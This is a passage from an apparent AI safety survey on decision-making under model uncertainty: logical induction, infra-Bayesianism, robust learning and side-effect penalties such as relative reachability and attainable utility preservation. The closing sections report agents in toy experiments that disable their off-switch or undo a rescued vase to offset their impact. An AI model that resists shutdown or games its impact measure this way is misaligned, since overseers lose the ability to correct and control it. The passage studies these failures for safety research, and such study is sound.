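An agent may also face the logical uncertainty described earlier, in which it has a true hypothesis but can't work out what the hypothesis predicts. The agent then can't use Bayes' rule to decide how much credit the hypothesis deserves. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty. For example, a person who hasn't calculated a very distant digit of π might reasonably give a 10 per cent probability that it is 7. But mathematics determines the digit, so an agent whose beliefs respect all the rules of logic must give either 0 or 100 per cent.

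An agent could start with imperfect beliefs about mathematics and update them whenever it proved something. Demski and Garrabrant explain that this agent would have the same problem as in the coin example. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution is consistent with every consequence of a sufficiently rich theory, so the agent has no correct hypothesis and its beliefs oscillate wildly as it proves more theorems.

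*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and others, proposes a different standard for good beliefs. It adapts the traditional requirement that a rational agent never accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Avoiding every Dutch book would require the agent to know every consequence of its beliefs, so the *logical induction criterion* requires only that no efficient betting strategy can exploit the agent. A strategy is efficient if a program can work out its bets in polynomial time, a standard limit on how fast computing time may grow with the size of a problem.

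The agent's probabilities act as prices. If it gives a statement a probability of 20 per cent, it will pay or accept 20p for a ticket worth £1 if the statement is true. A betting strategy exploits the agent if the strategy's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited.

Suppose each ticket pays £1 if a particular distant digit of π is 7. About a tenth of those digits are 7s, but the agent keeps pricing the tickets at 20p. A trader who sells it these tickets gains 20p nine times out of ten and loses 80p the other time, an average profit of 10p per ticket. To satisfy the criterion, the agent has to move its price towards 10p. Neither the agent nor the trader needs a true theory of the digits.

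A similar trader could exploit the agent's beliefs about the fair coin by buying tickets on heads below 40p and selling them above 60p. Under Bayes' rule, the agent can give weight only to hypotheses that predict every toss, and it has just two. The trader, by contrast, only needs to notice when prices are too extreme, and can stay out of the market the rest of the time.

*Logical Induction* acknowledges that the criterion has serious limits. The algorithm that satisfies it uses resources inefficiently, and it doesn't choose actions or even decide what to think about. Its guarantees hold only in the limit or after an unknown and possibly enormous amount of time. An agent could misprice the first million digits and still satisfy the criterion, so the guarantee wouldn't help the lorry driver at the bridge. Traders may also bet on statements that nobody ever proves or disproves, but nothing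 then shows which side was right. Similarly, traders could correct the drug machine's forecasts of recorded outcomes, but not its forecasts of harm that nobody ever records.

### Discovering an omitted possibility

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses with each other, so it can't reveal that all of them are bad. An agent can check this separately. If it is almost sure that a coin lands heads three quarters of the time, it should expect about 750 heads in the next 1,000 tosses. A count of 500 would be 18 standard deviations below that, which is good evidence that the true hypothesis is one it hasn't considered.

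Once the agent thinks of a new possibility, it has to assign it a probability and adjust its existing beliefs. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, under which the old possibilities keep the same probabilities relative to each other. Suppose the drug machine expects a safe level of the drug in 93 per cent of patients, too much in 5 per cent and too little in 2 per cent. It then learns that some patients may have an allergic reaction that prevents any reading. If it gives this a probability of 10 per cent, the other three probabilities fall to 83.7, 4.5 and 1.8 per cent. The rule gets its name because using Bayes' rule to rule out the allergic reaction would restore the original beliefs. The rule doesn't determine how probable the new possibility should be.

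One objection to reverse Bayesianism is that a new idea can change what old evidence means. Suppose the machine has always known that it works on the "renal ward" but has never had a concept of kidneys. When it learns that kidneys exist and affect how the body removes drugs, the ward's name becomes informative. The machine should now expect perhaps 64 per cent of levels to be safe instead of 93, although it has observed nothing new about the ward. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the old ratio of safe to unsafe levels.

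A defender could reply that the rule covers only the first step, and that the agent should then apply Bayes' rule to the name of the ward. That seems reasonable, but it requires the agent to go back over its old evidence, which it couldn't do if it had kept only its conclusions.

Replacing its model can also leave an agent without a well-defined goal, if the goal refers to things in the old model. The agent then can't plan until it has resolved the problem. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis* and argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving it.

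For example, the drug machine's reward might require between 10 and 20 units of the drug in the patient's blood. Its new model distinguishes drug that is bound to proteins from drug that is free, and only the free drug has any effect. In most patients a tenth of the drug is free, so the old goal could mean 10 to 20 units in total or 1 to 2 units of free drug, which are equivalent for these patients. In a patient with damaged kidneys, a fifth of the drug might be free. A total of 15 units would then meet the first version of the goal, but it would include 3 units of free drug, which is above the second version's limit of 2.

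More data about the patient's blood can't show which version is right, because the old goal never distinguished between them. A nurse who made the same discovery would have less trouble, since the nurse wants the patient to get better, and that aim doesn't refer to proteins. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about people, who can keep their values when their theory of physics changes because those values concern things like tables and chairs rather than atoms. The machine's reward depends only on a number of units, so somebody has to tell the machine what that number was for.

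## Planning with sets of possible worlds

Hypothesis B was right about the safety of the drug machine's dose, but it ended up with less probability than hypothesis A because A predicted pulse and temperature better. This wouldn't have happened if B had made no predictions about pulse and temperature, but Bayes' rule requires every hypothesis to give a probability to everything the agent observes. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) proposed hypotheses that describe part of the world and make no predictions about the rest.

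Suppose an agent reads an endless sequence of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to learn. The incomplete model "every even-numbered bit is 0" is the set of all probability distributions that give this claim probability 1. In one of them the odd-numbered bits are fair coin tosses, in another they are all 1s, and in a third they are the binary digits of π. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in the set.

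The set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. For example, if two sources both produce 0 at every even-numbered place, then tossing a coin to choose between them also gives 0 at those places. The set is also closed, meaning it includes its boundary. Statisticians call a closed, convex set of distributions a *credal set*.

### Betting on half of the bits

Kosoy's forecaster resembles the market in logical induction. It sets prices so that the gamblers who bet against it never profit as a group. Each incomplete model has gamblers who bet only when the prices conflict with that model.

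In a simplified version, one gambler starts with a thousandth of all the money and bets everything on 0 before each even-numbered bit. If a ticket that pays £1 costs 90p, each win multiplies the gambler's money by 1/0.9. After 66 wins at that price, the gambler would have more money than the whole group started with, which is impossible. The forecaster can therefore price a 0 at 90p or less at most 65 times. The gambler doesn't bet on the odd-numbered bits, so can't lose money on them, whatever their values.

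Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every true model on the list. Several can be true at once, since one might describe the even-numbered bits and another the odd-numbered ones. The result also covers forecasts of distant bits, whereas methods that assume nothing about the truth usually guarantee only short-term forecasts. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy does not analyse how much computation the forecaster needs.

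### The best worst case

An agent that acts on an incomplete model has no probabilities for whatever the model leaves open. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight. One way to decide is to value each policy at its lowest expected reward over the credal set C, then choose the policy with the highest such value:

best policy = arg max(π) min(μ in C) E[reward | μ, π]

Here π is a policy and μ is one of the distributions in C. This is the *maximin* rule.

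Suppose the drug machine can also give a weaker dose, which is safe for 80 per cent of patients whatever the state of their kidneys. The machine's world-model doesn't specify which ward it is on, only that up to 60 per cent of the patients may have damaged kidneys.

| Patients with damaged kidneys | Standard dose safe for | Weaker dose safe for |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 80% |
| 10% | 93% | 80% |
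| 60% | 64% | 80% |

The standard dose is worth 64 per cent in the worst case and the weaker dose is worth 80, so the machine gives the weaker dose. A machine that relied on the hospital's average of 10 per cent would give the standard one. The machine compares the doses by their worst *expected* result. Comparing them by their worst possible outcome wouldn't distinguish them, because either dose can go wrong for a particular patient.

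*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) traces beliefs of this kind to Daniel Ellsberg's work in 1961, and the justification for the maximin rule to axioms that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. According to one of these axioms, a person who likes two gambles equally is at least as happy to let a coin choose between them as to take either one. For example, an urn might hold red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on either colour might have no chance of winning, but tossing a fair coin to pick the colour gives an even chance whatever is in the urn. Savage's axioms require a person to assign red a single probability, and if that probability were one half, they would gain nothing from the coin.

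Engineers apply the same rule to sequences of decisions. In a *robust Markov decision process*, which Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui described in 2005, each state and action has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of one list. The value of a state is

V(s) = max(a) min(P) [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s')V(s')],

where P ranges over the set for that state and action. For example, the pump from earlier was really worth 67, but its model ignored breakdowns and valued it at 100. If the owner allowed for any chance of breaking from 0 to 1 per cent at each step, the robust value would be about 50, which is too low but safe to rely on.

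### Keeping to a plan

An agent using the maximin rule chooses a complete policy before it has observed anything. If it then updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule and chooses again, it may abandon its plan even though the plan already allowed for everything it has learned. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of sets of distributions that Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is designed to prevent this. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel, who writes as Diffractor, uses a coin to explain the problem.

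The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". It may be in either of two environments and assigns no probabilities to them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads"; if the coin shows tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

| Policy | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
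|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of what it shows | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows. Suppose the coin lands heads, which was equally likely in both environments. Saying "heads" would now earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" would earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan. With a bonus of 0.02 for saying "heads" at this point, it would break the plan, even though the bonus would raise the worst case of saying what the coin shows only from 0.25 to 0.26.

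The agent went wrong by forgetting what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That was worth 0.5 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so REVERSE HEADS is the environment in which it can least afford to earn nothing now. Infra-Bayesianism adds two numbers to each distribution μ in the set. The scale λ records how probable μ made the observations so far, and the offset b records the expected reward from the branches that the observations have ruled out. The agent then values an option at the minimum, over the whole set, of

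λ · E[reward] + b.

In the example, λ is 0.5 for both environments. Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The agent says "tails", as it planned. The scale λ matters when the observation's probability differs between environments. If it were 50 per cent in one and 1 per cent in the other, an agent that updated each environment separately and then treated them alike would ignore this fiftyfold difference.

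The offset makes an agent count rewards from a toss that it knows landed the other way. Without the offset, the agent could foresee that it might abandon the plan it now thinks best, so it would want to bind itself in advance. Ordinary Bayesian agents don't have this problem because their set contains only one distribution. The offset then adds the same amount to every option, so it can't affect the choice, and the infra-Bayesian update reduces to Bayes' rule.

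Diffractor and Kosoy also use worst cases to handle environments that respond to an agent's policy. Suppose a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. One can replace the predictor with a set of ordinary worlds, one for each possible prediction, and give the agent infinite reward if the prediction in its world is wrong. The worst world is then always one where the prediction is right, so the agent plans as if its policy determined the prediction. Diffractor calls this the "Nirvana trick".

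### What "learnable" means

If a fixed credal set contains the truth, an agent can use it to decide how to act. A learning agent starts with many candidate sets and has to find out which ones contain the truth. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and most objects fairly well, but people's behaviour can only be described by a set of distributions, and may depend on how the robot has treated them before.

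In their framework, a hypothesis assigns a credal set of possible observations to each action. In every round the environment may pick any distribution from that set, even one chosen to frustrate the agent. Let V be the best worst-case reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. Its *regret* over T rounds is

T · V − expected total reward.

A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if some algorithm keeps the regret after T rounds below a constant times Tᵖ, for some p less than 1, on every hypothesis in the class. The regret per round then shrinks towards zero. For instance, if regret grows like √T, 100 times as many rounds bring only 10 times as much regret. Comparing the agent with the best action in hindsight would be too demanding, because in some robust MDPs this kind of regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

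Appel and Kosoy's learner also uses a betting market, but accurate betting on the sets isn't enough for good decisions. Suppose a true hypothesis implies that an option's reward is at least 0.7. The actual reward is 0.8, but the market keeps predicting 0.9. Gamblers who rely on that hypothesis have no reason to bet against this prediction, since 0.9 is also at least 0.7. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic gambler who profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

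Whether a class of hypotheses is learnable depends mainly on how much an agent can lose under those that its observations barely distinguish from its current beliefs. Appel and Kosoy measure this with a version of the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which comes from earlier work on ordinary learning. If the coefficient shrinks fast enough as the hypotheses become harder to distinguish, and the agent can estimate well enough, the class is learnable.

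The theory applies to robust MDPs in which the agent plays T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it gives a regret bound of H√(S³AT), while the best earlier bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3). Cutting the average regret per episode to a tenth takes 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and 1,000 times as many under the old one. However, the new bound grows much faster with the number of states. One factor of H in the old bound comes from allowing larger total rewards. Without that factor, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for 10 states and two actions.

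They also improve the bound for linear robust bandits. A *bandit* is a problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and its choice doesn't change the options available later. Kosoy's previous bound grew with the square of the hypothesis class's dimension, and the new one grows in proportion to the dimension.

### Tests against Bayesian agents

These results are theorems about algorithms that nobody has run on a practical problem. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation. Their agent stores only the corners of its set, because the worst case always occurs at one of them. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

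The agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four bandits when its set contained a single distribution. Aryal and colleagues then gave it two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. It always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain that each arm's chance was at a particular end of its range, and some of these agents chose the first arm. The comparison is weak because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

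They also tested Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor was more than 55 per cent accurate. This is the best policy, but the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

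The most informative test is a bandit with a possible trap. One arm gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the agent also sometimes loses 1,000 points when it picks the 0.7 arm, while a safe world has no such trap. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was which, but none to whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always picked the arm with the highest expected reward.

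| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis, barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, leaving its median regret at 595.2.

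The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage over a Bayesian one came entirely from the Bayesian agent's mistaken prior. With a correct prior, the Bayesian agent did equally well in mostly risky worlds and far better in mostly safe ones. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of the penalty on each pull of the trapped arm. On average, the arm that may be trapped then scores 9.6 points less per pull than the other arm in a risky world and 0.4 points more in a safe one. Always avoiding that arm therefore gives a higher average score if more than 4 per cent of worlds are risky. A designer has good reason for caution if they can't tell whether the share is nearer 1 or 10 per cent, but not if they know it is 1 per cent.

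### The price of caution

An infra-Bayesian agent can remain cautious forever. In the bandit with two ranges, it will keep pulling the second arm even if the first has paid better a million times. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct because an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive to exploit the agent later. If there is no adversary and the arms always pay 0.7 and 0.4 on average, the agent loses an average of 0.3 per pull.

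Appel and Kosoy address this by including more specific hypotheses. If the agent also considers the hypothesis that the first arm always gives a reward of at least 0.6 on average, and this is true, an agent with low regret will eventually get an average reward of about 0.6 or more. In general, such an agent does about as well as its most optimistic true hypothesis allows. It assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but not about which hypothesis is true.

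The learner gets this result by experimenting, which is dangerous when there may be a trap. An agent would need to pull the suspect arm 459 times to have a 99 per cent chance of setting off the trap in a risky world. Over a long enough run, the learner's later gains make up for what it loses by experimenting, so it can lose 1,000 points several times and still have low regret. The bound for robust MDPs also assumes that every episode begins from the same starting state, but an agent that destroys its own computer gets no further episodes. Designers who worry about such actions may prefer an agent that avoids them and never learns whether they are safe.

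An agent could also keep the credal set and use another decision rule. Under *minimax regret*, it works out how far each option could fall short of the best option in the same world, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the table for the drug machine, the standard dose falls short by at most 16 percentage points, on the ward with the most damaged kidneys. The weaker dose falls short by up to 19, where all kidneys are healthy. Under this rule the machine would choose the standard dose, so the case for the weaker dose depends on Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule as well as on the credal set.

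### Who chooses the set

The drug machine's decision also depends on the assumption that up to 60 per cent of a ward's patients could have damaged kidneys. If the limit were 30 per cent, the standard dose would be safe for at least 81 per cent of patients and the machine would choose it. Infra-Bayesian agents don't need a prior over the worlds in the set, but somebody still has to decide which worlds to include.

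One option is to estimate the credal set from data. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) argues that a learner can infer such a set from a finite number of training sets, each drawn under somewhat different conditions. A hospital could compare records from several wards and build a set that covers the differences between them. This works if the next ward resembles those already on record. Records from ten ordinary wards would provide little information about a new kidney unit, and the resulting set might exclude it.

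Appel and Kosoy let the agent choose among many sets based on its experience, which makes the choice of each set less important, but the designer still chooses the list of sets. Some proposals for verified AI would have people write and check the sets.

A wide set of possible worlds is more likely to include the actual one, but it may give no guidance. If the designers at Thule had allowed an echo to have any cause, their set would have included echoes from the moon even though nobody had thought of them. But the officers would have had to consider both a real attack and a false alarm for every echo, with no probabilities for either. At worst, retaliating would start a war over nothing and waiting would lose them the chance to respond, so their decision would have depended entirely on which they thought worse.

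### Computational cost

An agent with a good list of sets still has to search for the worst case of every policy while it learns which sets are true. Appel and Kosoy did not try to make their algorithms efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first results on when a learner for robust bandits can run in polynomial time.

They solve a linear case, in which the arms and outcomes are points in two balls and the reward is a weighted sum of their coordinates. Each hypothesis is a list of linear equations that connect the arm to the average outcome. For instance, a hypothesis might specify how much of a drug is in the blood after each dose but not how much of it is bound to proteins.

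The learner keeps a region of combinations of arms and average outcomes that it treats as possible, and this region starts very small. It picks the arm with the best worst case within the region, pulls it repeatedly, and enlarges the region if the average result falls clearly outside. Because the region leaves out some bad outcomes at first, the learner is too optimistic and tries arms that may prove disappointing. These mistakes are rare because the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T. The learner never has to discover outcomes that the environment doesn't produce.

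A first version, which pulls each arm a fixed number of times before reconsidering, has regret that grows like T^(2/3). A second version reconsiders as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which reduces this to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on √T. (Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model.)

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. Examples include replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list) or giving the set of arms flat faces. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy when the true hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. An existing algorithm for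 adversarial bandits efficiently handles a short list of separate arms.

The problems that household robots and hospitals face don't resemble linear equations on a ball. Hardness results concern the worst problems of a given kind, so a method might still work on typical ones, but nobody has shown this for infra-Bayesian agents. Aryal and colleagues list larger hypothesis classes and continuous states as open problems.

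### Whether the truth must still be in a set

Kosoy calls the setting of incomplete models "partially realizable". The agent needs at least one set that contains the true distribution, but it doesn't need a hypothesis that describes the whole world. Kosoy and Pathak make the same assumption for their bandits.

Proponents reply that this requirement is much easier to satisfy. Appel and Kosoy point out that an exact Markov description of the physical world would need an astronomical number of states, while a true statement about some of its regularities can be short. An agent can also include the set of all distributions as a hypothesis. This set is certain to contain the truth, but it guarantees only what is true in every possible world.

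Useful claims are often slightly false. If one even-numbered bit in a thousand is a 1, the gambler who staked everything on 0 goes bankrupt at the first 1. A designer who expected errors could have used the claim that each even-numbered bit has at least a 99 per cent chance of being 0, whatever the earlier bits were. Kosoy gives a similar example of a sensor that sometimes reports a random value. Allowing for errors in this way protects against small errors the designer expected, but not against a mistake in something the designer took for granted. For example, the drug machine assumes that the weaker dose is safe for 80 per cent of patients on every ward. If a liver disease lowered that to 30 per cent on one ward, the machine would still choose the weaker dose, and its guarantee would be false.

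Even if the set contains the truth, the agent can still cause harm that the reward doesn't count. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, the reward is a known function of the agent's action and observation. If the delivery robot's credal set didn't constrain what happens to the rug, it would include every way the rug might get dirty. But the robot would earn the same reward in all of those worlds, so planning for the worst case wouldn't protect the rug.

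## Limiting effects on what the task and the model omit

The delivery robot crosses the rug because that takes 4 steps instead of 7 and its reward doesn't depend on the mud. Its designer could subtract λ points whenever the robot dirties a clean rug. Like the cleaning bill considered earlier, this penalty makes the robot take the longer route if λ is greater than 3.

This works only if the robot's model includes the rug. Otherwise the model predicts no change to the rug, so the predicted penalty is zero. Crossing then appears to cost 4 whatever λ is, and the robot crosses. A penalty on predicted changes can therefore make up for a variable the designer left out of the task, but not for one also missing from the model.

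General penalties on change don't require the designer to list everything the agent should leave alone, such as a rug. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested that such penalties would probably help because our surroundings already suit us fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. They also warned that practical systems were still far from having models rich enough to avoid side effects in general.

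### Kinds of side effect

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, classify harmful side effects by seven properties.

| Property | What it distinguishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild effects from dangerous ones | A self-driving car splashes pedestrians, or misses a construction worker's hand signal |
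| Reversibility | Effects that someone can undo from permanent ones | Someone can repaint a marked wall but can't unbreak a vase |
| Avoidability | Effects the agent can avoid from those it can't | Every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | Common effects from rare ones | A robot often dirties rugs in a house full of them |
| Stochasticity | Certain effects from chance ones | A robot scratches the wall on one slip in five |
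| Observability | Effects the agent can detect from those it can't | A robot sees a scratch, though it may not know that anyone minds |
| Exclusivity | Effects that stop the task from those that don't | A self-driving car waits for seagulls that won't move |

Mud on the rug doesn't stop the delivery, and effects of this kind are hard to identify in advance.

An agent can learn about such effects from complaints. In a method that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, the agent learns a penalty from people's feedback, then chooses the policy π that

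minimises the expected penalty, subject to V(best) − V(π) ≤ slack.

The slack is the amount of task performance that the owner will give up. With a slack of 3 steps, the delivery robot can take the route around the rug, but with a slack of 2 it crosses the rug, however much the owner hates the mud. The method is therefore unsuitable for preventing dangerous effects. However, the owner doesn't have to decide how many steps a dirty rug is equivalent to.

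Feedback can even protect a rug that is missing from the robot's model. If the owner complains whenever the robot crosses certain squares of the floor, the robot can attach a penalty to those positions, which its model does include. But if the owner then moves the rug, the robot will avoid bare floor and dirty the rug in its new place. The robot also has to dirty the rug at least once before anyone complains. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that feedback is expensive to collect and may be late or biased.

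### Asking what may change

An agent could instead ask before it changes anything. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of the world into three groups. The agent knows that it may change the free features and must not change the locked ones. The rest are unknown, and the agent treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. It finds its best safe plan by solving

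maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a), with x(s,a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature has changed.

Here x(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and r(s,a) is the reward for doing so. Further constraints keep the values of x(s,a) consistent with where each action leads. The result is a linear program, a standard type of problem, although it can become too large to solve.

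If the robot doesn't know whether it may dirty the rug, it goes around. Permission would save it three steps, but no owner wants to answer a question about every object in the house. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm first finds the *relevant* features. A feature is relevant if, under some set of answers, the robot's best plan would change it. A lamp behind the sofa isn't relevant if the best plan would leave it alone whatever the owner answered. The algorithm then chooses up to k relevant features to ask about.

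Suppose the robot may ask one question. It can cross the rug at a cost of 4, push a chair aside at a cost of 5, or avoid both at a cost of 7. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the owner refuses but wouldn't have minded about the chair. The robot then pays 7 when a different question would have let it pay 5, a regret of 2. If it asks about the chair, it may find out that the chair must stay when crossing the rug would have been fine, a regret of 3. It should therefore ask about the rug. For any set of questions Q, the largest possible regret is

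MR(Q) = max(π') [V(π') − V(Q,π')].

Each π' is a plan that would be best under some set of answers and that changes at most k unknown features. V(Q,π') is the value of the best plan available after asking Q, if the owner permits only the changes that π' makes. The agent asks the Q with the smallest MR(Q).

Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 trials in which a robot crossed a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm always found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and found them faster. Its advantage over a greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. A badly chosen question can't make the agent less safe, because everything the user hasn't permitted stays locked. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by the same three researchers, covers agents that start without a plan they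 know to be safe. These agents ask about as few side effects as possible until they find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

However, the method assumes that the agent knows the complete MDP, so a robot without a rug in its model would never ask about the rug. An agent that has the relevant information may also fail to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained language-model agents on examples of mistakes and then gave them tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, but none of the trained versions learned to ask.

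### Relative reachability

A general penalty on change needs no answers from the user, but it does need a measure of change. The main experiments with such measures date from 2018 to 2020 and used agents in simple games. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured how far an action puts other states out of reach. They defined the reachability of state y from state s as

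R(s; y) = max(π) E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps that the agent takes to get from s to y. This is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is just the chance of ever reaching y. The *relative reachability* penalty compares the current state s with some other state s':

d(s; s') = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s'; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over all states y

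Here |S| is the number of states. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times d.

Suppose the delivery robot's model includes the rug, and the robot can't clean it. The rug is clean in half of the model's states, and once the robot has dirtied it, the robot can't reach any of those states. With γ at 1, d is therefore 1/2. If the robot is penalized only once, it goes around the rug when λ/2 exceeds 3, or λ exceeds 6. Ordinary movement adds no penalty because the robot can always go back. If the model has no rug, the robot can still reach every state in it, so d is zero for both routes.

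Earlier methods penalised an agent for making one particular state, such as the starting state, unreachable. An agent that has broken one vase can't return to the starting state, so it would incur no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a box that blocked an agent's way. Under the older penalty, the agent pushed the box into a corner, where it could never be recovered. Under relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer path and pushed the box to the side.

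### What to compare the world with

The comparison state s' is known as the *baseline*. The agent's starting state is an obvious choice, but comparing against it also counts changes the agent didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. If the diner ate the sushi, that would be an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

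The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything. An agent penalized for deviating from this baseline lets the diner have the sushi, because that would have happened anyway. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call *offsetting*.

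*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. An action's effects can also be delayed, as when an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and it breaks two steps later. To count delayed effects, the agent has to simulate doing nothing more after the action.

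The table shows how agents behaved under relative reachability with γ below 1.

| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test | Box test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish away | Rescues the vase | Pushes the box to the side |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | Pushes the box to the side |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase | Pushes the box to the side |

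Krakovna and colleagues tuned λ for each test and gave each agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The exact method also requires computing how reachable every state is from every other, which means a million pairs for a world with only 1,000 states. They therefore considered the exact method impractical beyond small grids.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli replaced the ability to reach states with the ability to achieve other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s,a) be the most that the agent could earn from the i-th of these after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. *Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, changes the agent's reward to

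R(s,a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s,∅).

For example, the delivery robot might have one auxiliary goal, worth 10 points, of having a clean rug at the end of the day. Dirtying the rug reduces the points it can earn from this goal from 10 to 0. The fraction is then 1, so the penalty for dirtying the rug is λ, and the robot goes around it once λ exceeds 3.

Taking the absolute value penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, because doing so makes the agent better able to pursue nearly every goal. But the absolute value also penalizes harmless improvements.

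Turner and colleagues tested AUP with random auxiliary rewards in five small grid worlds. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt or block a moving pallet. An AUP agent that planned with a perfect model avoided all five. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the off-switch and vase tests.

A version of AUP without a model also failed the off-switch test. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step that the agent stays on, and the discount factor γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249, so the agent is penalized for a difference of only 1. If the agent instead compared disabling the switch with a simulation of doing nothing until the shutdown, the difference would be close to 250.

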